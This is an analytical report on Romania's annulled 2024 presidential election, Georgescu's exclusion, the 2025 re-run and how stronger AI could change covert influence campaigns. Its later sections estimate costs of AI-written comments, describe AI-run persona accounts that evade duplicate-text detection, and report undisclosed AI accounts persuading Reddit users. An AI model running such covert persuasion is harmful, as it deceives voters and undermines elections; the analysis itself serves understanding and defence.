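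Courts have also chosen narrower remedies. In March 2025, after a recount and a four-month investigation, the Bulgarian Constitutional Court found that 17 members of parliament had been unlawfully elected. Ragone notes that the court did not cancel the whole election.

### What else the judges could have done

A measure is *proportionate* if it serves a legitimate aim, no milder measure would serve that aim as well, and it does not do more harm than good. Protecting an election from illegal money is clearly a legitimate aim. It is harder to say whether the judges had to annul the whole election to achieve it.

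The court could have let the run-off go ahead on 8 December, with the files already public. This would have respected the 9.4 million first-round ballots and left the decision about Georgescu to the voters. But voters would have had only four days to judge files that people still dispute two years later, and Romania might have sworn in a president who owed his victory to undeclared money. This was a serious possibility, because most people who named a candidate in the 1 December exit poll preferred Georgescu to Lasconi.

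Sanctioning Georgescu would have put the burden on the person accused instead of on the voters. The judges wrote that the competent authorities should investigate and punish such conduct. A fine would have left the vote intact, but it would have been small compared with the benefit of winning the presidency. Barring him from the run-off would have been far more severe, since more than 2.1 million people had voted for him and nobody had proved that he organised the hidden campaign. The Venice Commission found that in most of its member states, a candidate whose violations lead to an annulment may still stand in the repeat election. A criminal conviction can change that, but Georgescu had none. When Romania later barred him from the re-run, ODIHR criticised it for basing eligibility requirements on court rulings instead of clear legal provisions.

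The judges could also have applied the remedy in Article 52 and repeated only the first round, on the second Sunday after the 6 December ruling, which was 15 December. That would have kept the same candidates and avoided a long extension of the president's term. But nine days would hardly have been enough to trace the money or remove the influence campaign from TikTok, and Georgescu would have entered the new vote as the most famous politician in the country.

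Until 6 December, the Court planned to review the election after the run-off. Waiting would have let Romanians abroad finish voting and given the judges more time. They might never have needed to annul anything if Lasconi had won, but if Georgescu had won, they would have had to cancel the victory of a president-elect, and his supporters would have concluded that the Court would accept only his defeat. Malawi's judges did wait, and annulled the election of a president who had been in office for months. Their ruling was credible partly because they had spent those months hearing evidence.

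A postponement of several weeks would have avoided many of these problems. The Court could have suspended the run-off, kept the first-round result provisional, and asked Georgescu, Lasconi, TikTok and the intelligence services for answers. By 7 January, TikTok had announced the network run from Turkey and journalists had reported the National Liberals' payments for influencers' videos, so the judges would have known much more about who had done what. If they had suspended the run-off on 5 December, when they met to discuss the complaints, the 53,000 people who voted abroad the next day would not have cast ballots for nothing.

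No rule expressly allowed such a delay. But the judges found the power to cancel the entire election in Article 146(f), and they would have had trouble explaining why that article did not also let them pause it. Iohannis's term was due to end on 21 December, but the judges could have let him stay until a successor took the oath, as they did after the annulment.

Postponement had risks too. Georgescu would have remained a finalist under suspicion, possibly with the same hidden help. The criminal cases are still open two years later, so investigators could not have finished in a few weeks, and the judges might have faced the same choice in January. Postponement would also have kept an unpopular outgoing president in office while the judges deliberated, but the annulment kept him there too, without an election date, and the country did not vote again for five months.

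On this comparison, the annulment of 6 December was disproportionate. The judges had good reason to stop the run-off and to ask how a candidate with no declared budget had obtained so much paid promotion. But a pause would have protected voters from the same danger while leaving the court free to resume or cancel the election later. If the judges had heard the candidates and then annulled the first round in January over the unlabelled advertising and undeclared money, their decision would have been much harder to attack, even if it had led to the same re-run.

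## What the annulment led to

The judges annulled the election so that Romanians could hold a fairer one, so the re-run is the best evidence on whether annulment works as a remedy. When Romanians voted again five months later, turnout was high and polling stations were orderly. But they could not vote for the man who had led the polls, and the hidden campaigning that the judges had objected to returned, both for and against most of the candidates.

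### Georgescu's exclusion

Georgescu applied to stand in the re-run on 7 March 2025. Two days later the Central Electoral Bureau refused to register him, by 10 votes out of 14 (I.Ghe., *2025 presidential elections*, 2025). On 11 March the Constitutional Court unanimously upheld the refusal. He was then leading the polls with 40% (JURIST, *Romania court upholds decision barring presidential candidate Georgescu from upcoming election*, 2025). A first-round win was practically impossible, although the Polish research institute PISM thought he could have achieved one (*Tensions Build in Romania after Leading Candidate Blocked from Presidential Election Re-Run*, 2025). He would have needed the votes of more than half of all registered voters, or at least about nine million, and all eleven candidates together received only 9.4 million on 4 May.

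The Bureau rejected 13 applicants, 11 of them on technical grounds. ODIHR reports that the Bureau rejected the other two, Georgescu and Diana Șoșoacă, because of earlier Court rulings. When the Court excluded Șoșoacă in October 2024, it said that candidates must already meet the requirements of the presidential oath when they register, including respect for the constitution and the defence of democracy. In December, the Court found in Ruling 32 that one candidate had broken the campaign rules. Combining the two rulings, the Bureau reasoned that a candidate who ignores electoral procedures "violates the very obligation to defend democracy", according to the Court's decision as quoted by the news site Stiripesurse. The Bureau concluded that it could not establish that Georgescu now met the oath's requirements.

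One appellant argued that the Bureau may check only the conditions set by law, according to the decision's text in the newspaper Bursa. The Bureau answered that the formal side of a candidacy could not outweigh matters on which the Court had already ruled, as Lupășteanu (2025) reports in *Central Electoral Bureau takes into account fundamental aspects already ruled by CCR*. The judges agreed with the Bureau. According to Marinescu (2025), in *CCR*, they acknowledged that neither earlier ruling explicitly barred Georgescu, but held that both contained principles for checking who may stand.

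The Court's president also explained in a 2025 statement that an annulment concerns the whole electoral process, while registration concerns whether one person meets the conditions to run. This makes Georgescu's exclusion harder to defend, because the judges had annulled the process without hearing him and the Bureau then treated their ruling as a finding about him personally.

### Protests and lawsuits

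On 8 December 2024, the day of the cancelled run-off, more than a hundred of Georgescu's supporters gathered at closed polling stations, and he joined them. AUR then organised marches in Bucharest that drew tens of thousands of people on 12 January and 1 March, and several thousand on 22 February. The marchers wanted the authorities to hold the cancelled second round instead of rerunning the whole election. New protests followed the Bureau's decision in March, and pro-European demonstrators held their own rally on 15 March.

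The marches were mostly peaceful. Police arrested three people on 12 January for carrying knives or other forbidden items, and about fifteen over the whole period. The protests ended in May 2025, after the run-off.

Opponents of the annulment also went to court, but judges dismissed more than 200 requests to overturn it. The one exception came on 24 April, ten days before the new vote, when the Court of Appeal in Ploiești suspended the Constitutional Court's ruling. The High Court reversed that decision the next day.

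### The new election

The results come from ODIHR's final report.

| Candidate | Support | 4 May 2025 | 18 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Simion | AUR | 40.96% | 46.40% |
| Nicușor Dan | Independent | 20.99% | 53.60% |
| Crin Antonescu | Governing coalition | 20.07% | |
| Victor Ponta | Independent | 13.04% | |
| Elena Lasconi | USR, which switched to Dan in April | 2.68% | |
| Turnout | | 53.21% | 64.72% |

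Simion's 41% was almost exactly what Georgescu had been polling before his exclusion, and slightly more than the two men's combined 36.8% in November 2024. Excluding Georgescu therefore did not shrink the nationalist vote. Simion lost because he gained only 1.5 million votes between the rounds, while Dan gained 4.2 million.

AUR claims that the parties in power cancelled the first election to save themselves. If that was their aim, the rerun did not achieve it. Their candidate, Antonescu, missed the run-off by about 87,000 votes, and Prime Minister Ciolacu resigned the next day. This does not disprove the motive, because nobody could have known in December how the rerun would turn out.

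Turnout in the run-off was almost ten points higher than in the 2019 run-off. Defenders of the annulment can cite this as evidence that people had not given up on elections, but both sides had strong reasons to vote whatever they thought of the institutions running the election. Many voters thought a lot was at stake and feared the other candidate. Several parties and eliminated candidates backed Dan because of what they saw as a rise in extremism, while Simion's supporters had been told for months that the state had stolen an election from them.

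Simion declared himself the winner when the polls closed, conceded later that night, and on 20 May asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election. He alleged foreign interference and false stories that portrayed him as an extremist. In January he had called the Court's annulment of the 2024 election a coup. The judges unanimously dismissed his request on 22 May.

### Hidden campaigning in the re-run

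In January 2025 the government changed the rules with an emergency ordinance that applied only to the rerun. All campaign material now had to carry a label, and the definition of political advertising covered indirect promotion, such as the videos about an unnamed ideal president. Platforms had to remove illegal material within five hours of being notified.

The new rules did not stop the hidden campaigning. ODIHR's observers found widespread attempts to manipulate the online visibility of most candidates before and during the campaign. They recorded bots, troll farms (groups of people paid to post under false identities) and AI-generated material, and concluded that the labelling rule had largely failed to deter violations.

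The platforms' reports also show coordinated networks. Besides the 660 accounts that Meta removed, TikTok announced two days before the run-off that it had dismantled two covert networks, which it believed were operating from Romania and which had about 90 accounts in total. It had also removed some 25,000 fake accounts during the campaign. This number resembles the SRI's figure from 2024 only by coincidence, because TikTok was counting all the fake accounts it had removed and did not describe them as one network. These totals depend partly on how hard each company looked, so they cannot show whether there was less manipulation than in 2024.

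Undisclosed promotion continued too. Both finalists kept campaigning in the five days between the first round and the official start of the second campaign, when the campaign rules did not apply. They and their supporting parties published unlabelled material. The Permanent Electoral Authority asked the platforms who had paid for online advertisements that the Bureau wanted removed, but received no answer. Six months after the first election, the authority still could not find out who was behind an unlabelled advertisement.

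Campaign finance improved in one respect relevant to Ruling 32, in that both finalists' campaigns in the re-run declared spending. Georgescu had declared none in 2024, whereas Dan declared about €12.1 million for the two rounds of the re-run and AUR about €13.8 million. These declarations may be incomplete, since the authority could check only the documents that candidates gave it.

The observers also reported problems with stricter enforcement. The Bureau issued more than 6,000 decisions on online content and asked platforms to remove material more than 10,500 times. It published 3,022 of those decisions in the last four days before the run-off, and some contained errors. The term "political actor" determined who had to label their posts, and the Bureau applied it inconsistently and sometimes very broadly. Some private citizens had posts removed in which they had praised or criticised a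 candidate. Others told ODIHR that they had stopped writing about politics for fear of a fine. The Bucharest Court of Appeal rejected all 89 complaints against the Bureau's decisions, sometimes ruling within half an hour of the hearing.

ODIHR described voting and counting in the 2025 election as orderly in the polling stations its observers visited, and found broad public confidence in the voter register. Vot Corect, a coalition of Romanian groups that sent more than 1,200 observers to the run-off, also considered the election technically well organised. But the coalition said AUR had deliberately spread false claims and rumours of fraud that undermined confidence, according to EPDE's *Preliminary Report on the Observation of the 2025 Presidential Elections*.

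### Trust in institutions and support for AUR

Critics say the annulment damaged trust in the state. The surveys below give this claim some support but are a poor test of it. The figures for 2024, 2025 and January 2026 come from the Green European Journal, and those for autumn 2026 come from ACTMedia's *INSCOP survey* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the annulment | IRES | Opinion of the decision | 62% called it bad |
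| July 2025 | INSCOP | Trust in institutions | Presidency nearly 35%, Parliament 14.5% |
| January 2026 | INSCOP | Trust in institutions | Presidency about 28%, Parliament just under 12% |
| January 2026 | CURS | Trust in politicians | Georgescu 36%, Simion 32%, Dan 31% |
| September 2026 | INSCOP | Party preference | AUR 39.7% |
| 26 October to 2 November 2026 | INSCOP | Party preference | AUR 34.6% |

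The IRES figure is the most direct evidence, and it shows that most Romanians disliked the decision from the start, but it does not measure how much trust they had lost. The INSCOP series on institutions cannot compare trust before and after the annulment because it begins after the re-run. It also covers the presidency and Parliament rather than the Constitutional Court, which made the decision.

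The fall between July 2025 and January 2026 has other plausible causes. Dan's first government, under Ilie Bolojan, raised taxes and cut spending to reduce the largest budget deficit in the EU. Voters who disliked those measures could have lost faith in the president and Parliament regardless of the annulment. The Green European Journal gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell whether Georgescu's four-point lead over Simion is more than chance.

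AUR stayed at about 40% in the polls for 18 months, according to Dumbraveanu (2026), in *Peisajul politic se schimbă înaintea alegerilor din 2028*. That is close to Simion's share in May 2025, so AUR seems to have kept the voters who moved to him after Georgescu's exclusion. Its support fell in the autumn of 2026, after a new government was formed. The political scientist Cristian Pîrvulescu attributes the drop to the end of the government crisis and sees no deeper change in voters' views, according to Novacovici (2026), in *De ce a scăzut AUR puternic în sondaje*. The party lost five points in two months while the annulment was still unresolved, so everyday politics must account for a good part of its support.

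The annulment remains a grievance for AUR, whose supporters say the 2024 election was stolen and Georgescu is the rightful president. In November 2025, Georgescu dismissed Romania's elections, including the Bucharest municipal vote, as "a farce". Luciana Alexandra Ghica, a political scientist at the University of Bucharest, told the Green European Journal that such narratives are unlikely to fade quickly.

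### The criminal complaints

One organisation, the Association for Freedom and Social Equality, submitted all 600 complaints behind the prosecutors' case, according to Năstase (2026) in *Prosecutor General's Office opens "in rem" criminal case*. The association ran a project called "Wave of Democracy". The complaints target the people it holds responsible for cancelling the first round, and allege offences ranging from abuse of office and obstructing electoral rights to crimes against humanity.

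Prosecutors opened the case on 27 July 2026 and stress that the law requires them to open one for any complaint that meets the formal conditions. The association has since filed another complaint, against officials in the Prosecutor General's Office who allegedly treated the 600 complaints as administrative matters. So far the case shows only that organised opposition to the annulment has continued.

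### The ruling as a precedent

Critics also fear that other governments will copy the Romanian decision. In Romania, the Bureau and the Court have already used Ruling 32 as a precedent to keep Georgescu off the ballot. But the judges have not made annulment a routine answer to online manipulation. They refused to annul the re-run when the candidate Sebastian-Constantin Popescu asked them to, and again when Simion did.

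Another country would be using Romania's annulment as a precedent if its government or courts cited the case to justify cancelling a vote or barring a candidate. An annulment alone would not show this, since courts in Austria, Kenya and elsewhere had cancelled elections long before Romania's did.

Poland's 2025 presidential election was an early test of whether other governments would follow Romania's example. Before the vote, the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, warned of an "unprecedented" Russian attempt to influence it through cyber-attacks, sabotage and disinformation. The nationalist Karol Nawrocki then beat the candidate of the main governing party, and the government let the result stand despite having a motive to challenge it. But Poland had no equivalent of Romania's declassified files or of its nearly unknown candidate who declared no spending, so the Polish government's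 restraint is weak evidence of what a less scrupulous government would do.

A government that wanted to annul an election could cite the Romanian case, in which an EU member state cancelled a presidential election on the basis of intelligence notes and the European Court of Human Rights declined to examine whether this was justified. Its opponents could cite the Venice Commission, which responded to the case by setting out conditions that Ruling 32, the decision annulling the election, would probably not meet.

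### What nobody can observe

The re-run supports the annulment's defenders on one important point. Romania chose a president in a competitive election, with a reliable count and two finalists who declared substantial spending. The critics are right that the state removed the favourite on weak legal grounds and that hidden campaigning continued. The exclusion weakens the case for annulment more than the surveys do, because voters never got to decide again on the candidate whose victory the judges had cancelled.

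Nobody can observe whether Romania would have been better off without the annulment. Polls suggest that Georgescu would have been the favourite against Lasconi on 8 December. If he had won, trust might have fallen further under a president whose campaign was under criminal investigation, or his voters might have trusted the state more because it had respected their choice. The effect of his exclusion is also uncertain. Simion ran in his place and lost by about 830,000 votes, but Georgescu was better known and might have won.

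## What AI contributed in 2024 and what stronger AI would change

The hidden campaigning in both elections involved two kinds of AI. TikTok's recommendation algorithm chose which videos Romanians saw, and generative AI made some of the material in the feed. The algorithm was essential to Georgescu's promotion in 2024, because copied clips and bought comments would have reached few people without it. There is little evidence that generative AI contributed much that year. People produced most of the known material by filming the candidate, re-editing the clips, writing instructions for commenters and praising him on livestreams for money.

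### How much of the content was synthetic

In 2024 TikTok's rules required users to label realistic AI-generated content and banned fake endorsements by public figures. In its public updates on the election, TikTok reported how many fake accounts, likes, followers and impersonators it had removed, but not how many AI-generated posts. Journalists saw mostly ordinary footage. ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers* describes a removed pro-Georgescu account that had posted clips of him at church, doing judo, running and appearing on podcasts. The main exception is a network of Facebook pages and cloned websites that prosecutors said in September 2025 had used AI-generated material. No one has published a figure for the amount.

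Operators elsewhere also made little use of synthetic content in the autumn of 2024. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified only four accounts that shared AI-generated images in a coordinated network active around the American presidential election.

AI-generated content was easier to find in the re-run. *New elections in Romania* (Preoteasa, 2025) describes a University of Urbino study of 45,272 Facebook posts published by 1,454 accounts between 17 and 24 April 2025. Many of the posts included AI-generated images. The researchers started from lists of suspicious accounts compiled by volunteers, so their sample cannot show how common such images were on Facebook as a whole.

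Three of the pages, România Eternă, România Modernă and România Autentică, each had between 115,000 and 132,000 followers. They published near-identical posts within about nine seconds of one another. Much of their content looked harmless, such as pictures of lonely children or old people with a birthday cake. Around the vote on 4 May they switched to politics, praising Donald Trump, attacking the EU and supporting Georgescu.

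The London company Refute, which sells tools for detecting disinformation, counted about 32,500 TikTok videos with slogans supporting Simion or Georgescu, which had 40 million likes in total. *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff* reports that many were inauthentic copies and some were AI-generated. The AI-generated videos often paired a political message in the audio with mundane, unrelated pictures. Refute did not publish a separate count of them. Almost half of the likes came from abroad, which Refute took as a sign that the operation targeted Romanian emigrants, although likes bought from foreign accounts would produce the same pattern.

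A stricter count gives a much smaller audience. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* found about 1.2 million likes on the suspicious accounts promoting Georgescu and 750,000 on those promoting Simion. Together, these are about a twentieth of Refute's total. The paper warned that much of this engagement may also have been fake.

*TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) states that, across 30 European countries in the first half of 2025, users labelled more than 8.7 million videos as AI-made and TikTok labelled about 5.5 million automatically. TikTok removed fewer than 25,000 AI-generated items for breaking its rules, 53% fewer than in the previous period. The drop could mean that people broke the rules less often or that TikTok caught them less often. These sources do not show how many Romanians saw synthetic political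 content in 2025, or whether it changed any votes.

The AI that ranked the videos is no better understood. VSquare points out that neither Ruling 32 nor the intelligence notes explained how the operation had affected TikTok's algorithm. People may also have intervened in the ranking. Preoteasa reports that Expert Forum, a Romanian think tank, has asked for research into "heating", in which TikTok employees manually promote selected videos.

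### Accounts

TikTok's figures suggest that the people behind the fake accounts had trouble registering them. Between September and 6 December 2024, the company blocked more than 400,000 spam accounts in Romania during registration and removed another 115,000 fake accounts that had got through. More than three-quarters of the accounts it caught were therefore blocked before they could post, though the figures don't include accounts it missed.

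Better language models do little about this obstacle. Platforms check phone numbers, devices and internet addresses at sign-up, and an operator still has to buy or steal those. AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own using ordinary software, can fill in the forms but don't provide the thousands of phones an operator would need.

AI makes more difference after an account is created. The commenting accounts that TikTok traced to a seller in Turkey had about three followers each and little to make them look like real people. In one suspicious group that Luceri and colleagues found in the United States, 21 of 68 accounts still had usernames automatically generated by TikTok. Giving an account a personality, a few months of posts about football and a circle of online friends used to take human work. A model can do this for thousands of accounts at once, each with its own interests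 and way of writing.

This would have mattered in Romania, where real and fake supporters were already hard to tell apart. TikTok identified 76 accounts as existing only to promote Georgescu. They stood out because they posted about nothing else, a pattern operators could now easily avoid. During the re-run, Expert Forum complained that there was no transparent, standard way to tell a genuine supporter from an account posing as one, and that an email address proved nothing (Spotmedia's *Georgescu's promotion method on TikTok has been taken over*).

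AI may also reduce the skill an operator needs. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* reports that, according to the declassified files, "a highly skilled digital marketing firm" was probably behind the campaign. A less experienced group could now get much of the planning such a firm provides from a model, though it would still have to learn by trial and error what TikTok fails to catch.

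### Comments

Many of the fake supporters who commented for Georgescu in 2024 repeated themselves, and EDMO lists repetitive comments across several platforms among the signs of automation. The accounts probably repeated comments because original ones would have taken too long to write. If each took 20 seconds, one person would have needed nearly six years of full-time work to write 2.1 million original comments, the number in the prosecutors' case.

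A language model removes almost all of that cost. If a comment is 40 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and a million tokens cost $10, writing all the comments would cost about $840. Even if reading the videos first made the job ten times as expensive, the bill would be less than 3% of the $290,225 that prosecutors say Peșchir paid out. The model could also write in natural Romanian, which a foreign operator in 2024 might have struggled to produce, and make each comment different, which weakens detection methods that look for matching text.

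But the comments' main purpose was to make TikTok's software treat Georgescu as a trend, and a string of emoji can do that. In a 2025 investigation of 519 TikTok accounts and more than four million comments, journalists at Context.ro found that supporters of several candidates in the re-run were using emoji systematically to raise their visibility. Better writing would add little to this effect. It would mainly help the comments escape removal and convince the people who read them.

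### Conversations

The commenters of 2024 could do little if a sceptical viewer answered them. Current models can keep arguing for as long as the viewer wants, and recent experiments show that they do this very well.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic, and AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

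| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 survey workers | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours with a training tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 4.1 |

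In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The researchers traced most of the AI's advantage to how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

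This finding matters for covert accounts because an account posing as a pensioner from Cluj would not be believable if it answered within a second with 300 words of statistics. It has to write like a person, which removes the main source of AI's advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater and far better than bought comments do, and an operator could run thousands of such accounts at once.

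Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The fading may not matter much for an election, since many Romanians chose Georgescu in the last few days before the vote.

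Covert persuasion did much worse in the experiment that tested it over a longer period. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, while the other two used an ordinary chatbot. The third group then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21.

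The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. Their covert chatbot could discuss politics only after the subject came up, while a fake TikTok account can raise it unprompted. But viewers can scroll past, so the Romanian case is probably closer to the covert condition than to the open one.

Changing someone's vote is harder than changing their view of a policy. Before the 2024 American election, researchers had people chat for about six minutes with a bot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris bot, and Harris's supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump bot, according to Smithsonian magazine. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland in 2025. The Polish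 result is more relevant to Romania, though participants there were also choosing between leading candidates they had already heard of.

Other experiments suggest that operators would not have to rely on true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for it or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief. Telling a model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But conversations promoting a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while those arguing against one had a large effect. An operation that depends on viewers passing its message on, as the one in Romania partly did,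 would gain less from such conversations than the change in belief suggests.

### Videos

The Telegram channel Propagator gave Georgescu's promoters plenty of videos in 2024, but the time volunteers needed to alter and post them limited the campaign. Generative tools can turn one clip into hundreds that differ in images, voice and wording. That would make it harder to find coordinated accounts by looking for similar content, the method Wohlert and colleagues used.

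Yet the operators of 2025 seem to have made little use of this possibility. Refute found the same AI-generated clips on many accounts, including some with almost identical names. The operators may have lacked the skill to vary the clips, or had no need to because the copies were getting past moderation.

A campaign for a real candidate also has limited use for synthetic footage. Footage of Georgescu on a horse was good material because he really was riding it. AI would be more useful for attacking rivals with invented recordings, making a candidate appear to speak to each county about its own problems, or promoting someone who comes across badly on camera.

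More videos do not necessarily bring more viewers. If one clip in a thousand became a hit (an invented rate), Propagator's 1,800 items would produce about two hits. Making 18,000 would produce 18 only if the additional clips were as good as the first ones and did not compete with them for the same people. TikTok's algorithm would still determine which clips spread.

### Influencers

The campaign of videos about an ideal president needed influencers with their own audiences. Preoteasa reports that one of its hashtags drew 2.4 million views in two months. Somebody had to find these influencers, agree a price, send instructions and check that they had posted. An AI agent could do most of this work for thousands of small influencers and adapt the script to each one's usual style.

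Stronger AI could make recruiting influencers cheaper, but it could not supply their followers' trust or keep the influencers quiet. The Romanian influencers who were offered €1,000 a video had the emails to prove it. Each additional influencer is another possible witness, so cheaper recruitment also makes exposure more likely.

Operators could avoid this risk by building audiences without influencers, as the owners of the three Facebook pages from the re-run did. Each page gained more than 100,000 followers with sentimental material, much of it the kind that AI produces at almost no cost, and the owners then used the pages for politics. Some of those followers may be fake. If most are real, AI has already made it cheaper to build an audience, which influence operations used to pay for.

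### Payments

AI changes the financial side of an influence operation least. An AI agent could have managed more payments than the 19 or so a day that prosecutors attribute to Peșchir, but each payment would still have left a record of its sender and recipient. Buying accounts, phone numbers and computing power also leaves traces.

But AI could reduce how many people an operator has to pay. Investigators learned about the 2024 campaign largely through those people: streamers who had received gifts, influencers who had received offers, and a seller of comments. If software writes the comments and runs the accounts, the operator may not need the seller. If operators use an AI company's model, the company will have records that could help investigators, but if they run a model on their own computers, no one else will have those records. Tracing who ordered a campaign, already the weakest part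 of the Romanian case, would become harder.

### AI in campaigns since 2024

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI may have missed more successful operations that were better hidden.

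There is also direct evidence of AI-run accounts arguing with strangers. Unidentified researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and stopped after a public backlash. Reddit then let the forum's moderators release the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) uses this archive to study how the accounts presented their identities, claimed authority and aligned themselves with the people they addressed. The forum is a much easier setting than the comments under a TikTok video because its members come to be persuaded, but the experiment shows that AI accounts can take part in a public debate without disclosing what they are.

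A coordinated group of such accounts would differ from the networks of 2024 mainly in its flexibility. Organisers in Romania sent out a hashtag or an emoji, and everyone repeated it. AI accounts can pursue the same goal while posting different things, so from outside they would look more like a crowd of volunteers than a bot farm. When the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's videos on 20 November, such a group could have taken minutes to spread the story that the state was silencing him, in thousands of different wordings and in reply to whatever each viewer had just written.

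Legal campaigns have used AI on a much larger scale. In the November 2026 US midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, according to Tadepalli. The Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli infers from this that the advertisements did not work.

That inference is weak because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. People also watch advertisements passively, whereas in the experiments, AI was most persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message.

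CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns also used AI to exchange text messages with voters, mostly to hear their views but sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and at most 340 long conversations.

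### Whether attention is the real limit

Sceptics take such figures as proof that attention, not persuasive content, is scarce. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is much easier than getting someone's attention. Tadepalli adds that people in experiments have agreed to read long messages and treat the AI as a trusted source, while a doorstep canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that posts differ far more in how many people see them than in how strongly they persuade each person, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

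Cost estimates support the same conclusion. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates, as Simon reports it, that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, including the expense of reaching voters. That is cheaper, but not dramatically so. At those rates, winning the 233,761 votes that might have decided whether Georgescu reached the run-off would have cost $11 million to $17.5 million. Peșchir's $290,225 would have paid to persuade about 3,900 to 6,000 voters. These are American prices from 2025, and newer models may do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

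The evidence from Romania supports the sceptics on the central point. The organisers put most of their effort and money into getting their content seen. The clips were simple, and the comments were often just a name.

By a rough calculation, private conversations alone would have added few votes. If an operator had messaged all nine million Romanian TikTok users and 1.7% had replied, about 153,000 people would have talked to the AI. Even on the generous assumption that the 12.9-point effect in Hackenburg's experiments meant 12.9% of them changed sides, Georgescu would have gained about 20,000 votes. That is less than a tenth of the 233,761, though several times Lasconi's 2,740-vote lead over Ciolacu.

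The sceptics' argument is less convincing for public conversations. When an AI account answers someone under a popular video, thousands of others may read the exchange without replying to a message themselves. The experiments measured only the effect on the person in the conversation, so nobody knows how large the effect on onlookers would be. Comments also brought Georgescu attention in the first place, if VIGINUM is right about how they influenced TikTok's algorithm. Where fake activity can raise a video in the feed, AI that makes such activity cheaper and harder to recognise also makes it cheaper to get a video seen.

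Georgescu was also little known, unlike the candidates in most of these experiments, and a short clip in the right feed could introduce him to voters without making any argument. Today's models are unlikely to do this much better than clips with a horse and a popular song did in 2024. They would make a bigger difference afterwards, when people who had just discovered him went to the comments to ask who he was.

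## How to defend an election against such campaigns

Much of what Georgescu's promoters did in 2024 already broke a rule. Romanian law required a code on campaign material, TikTok banned political advertising, and the DSA obliged the company to look for risks to elections. But the authorities enforced these rules so late that the judges had only drastic choices left. Acting earlier harms voters much less. Checking a large donor's payments in October would have inconvenienced one man, while annulling the election in December voided 9.4 million ballots.

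### Before the campaign

The EU's regulation on political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025, five months after the re-run. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, every political advertisement, online or offline, must carry a label, and the public must be able to find out who paid for it, how much, and which audience the advertiser targeted. Osborne Clarke (2025), a law firm, notes that the rules cover any political advertisement shown in the EU, even if the sponsor is based elsewhere. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy such advertising in the three months before a vote. On 12 October 2026 the Commission launched a pilot version of a public repository that will show where the money for each online advertisement came from.

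Under these rules, whoever hired influencers to describe an ideal president would have had to name the sponsor. That might have helped the influencers as well as their viewers. The technology site ITMania reported that, after the first round, several influencers said they had not known about Georgescu's pro-Russian views or his plans to take Romania out of NATO and the EU.

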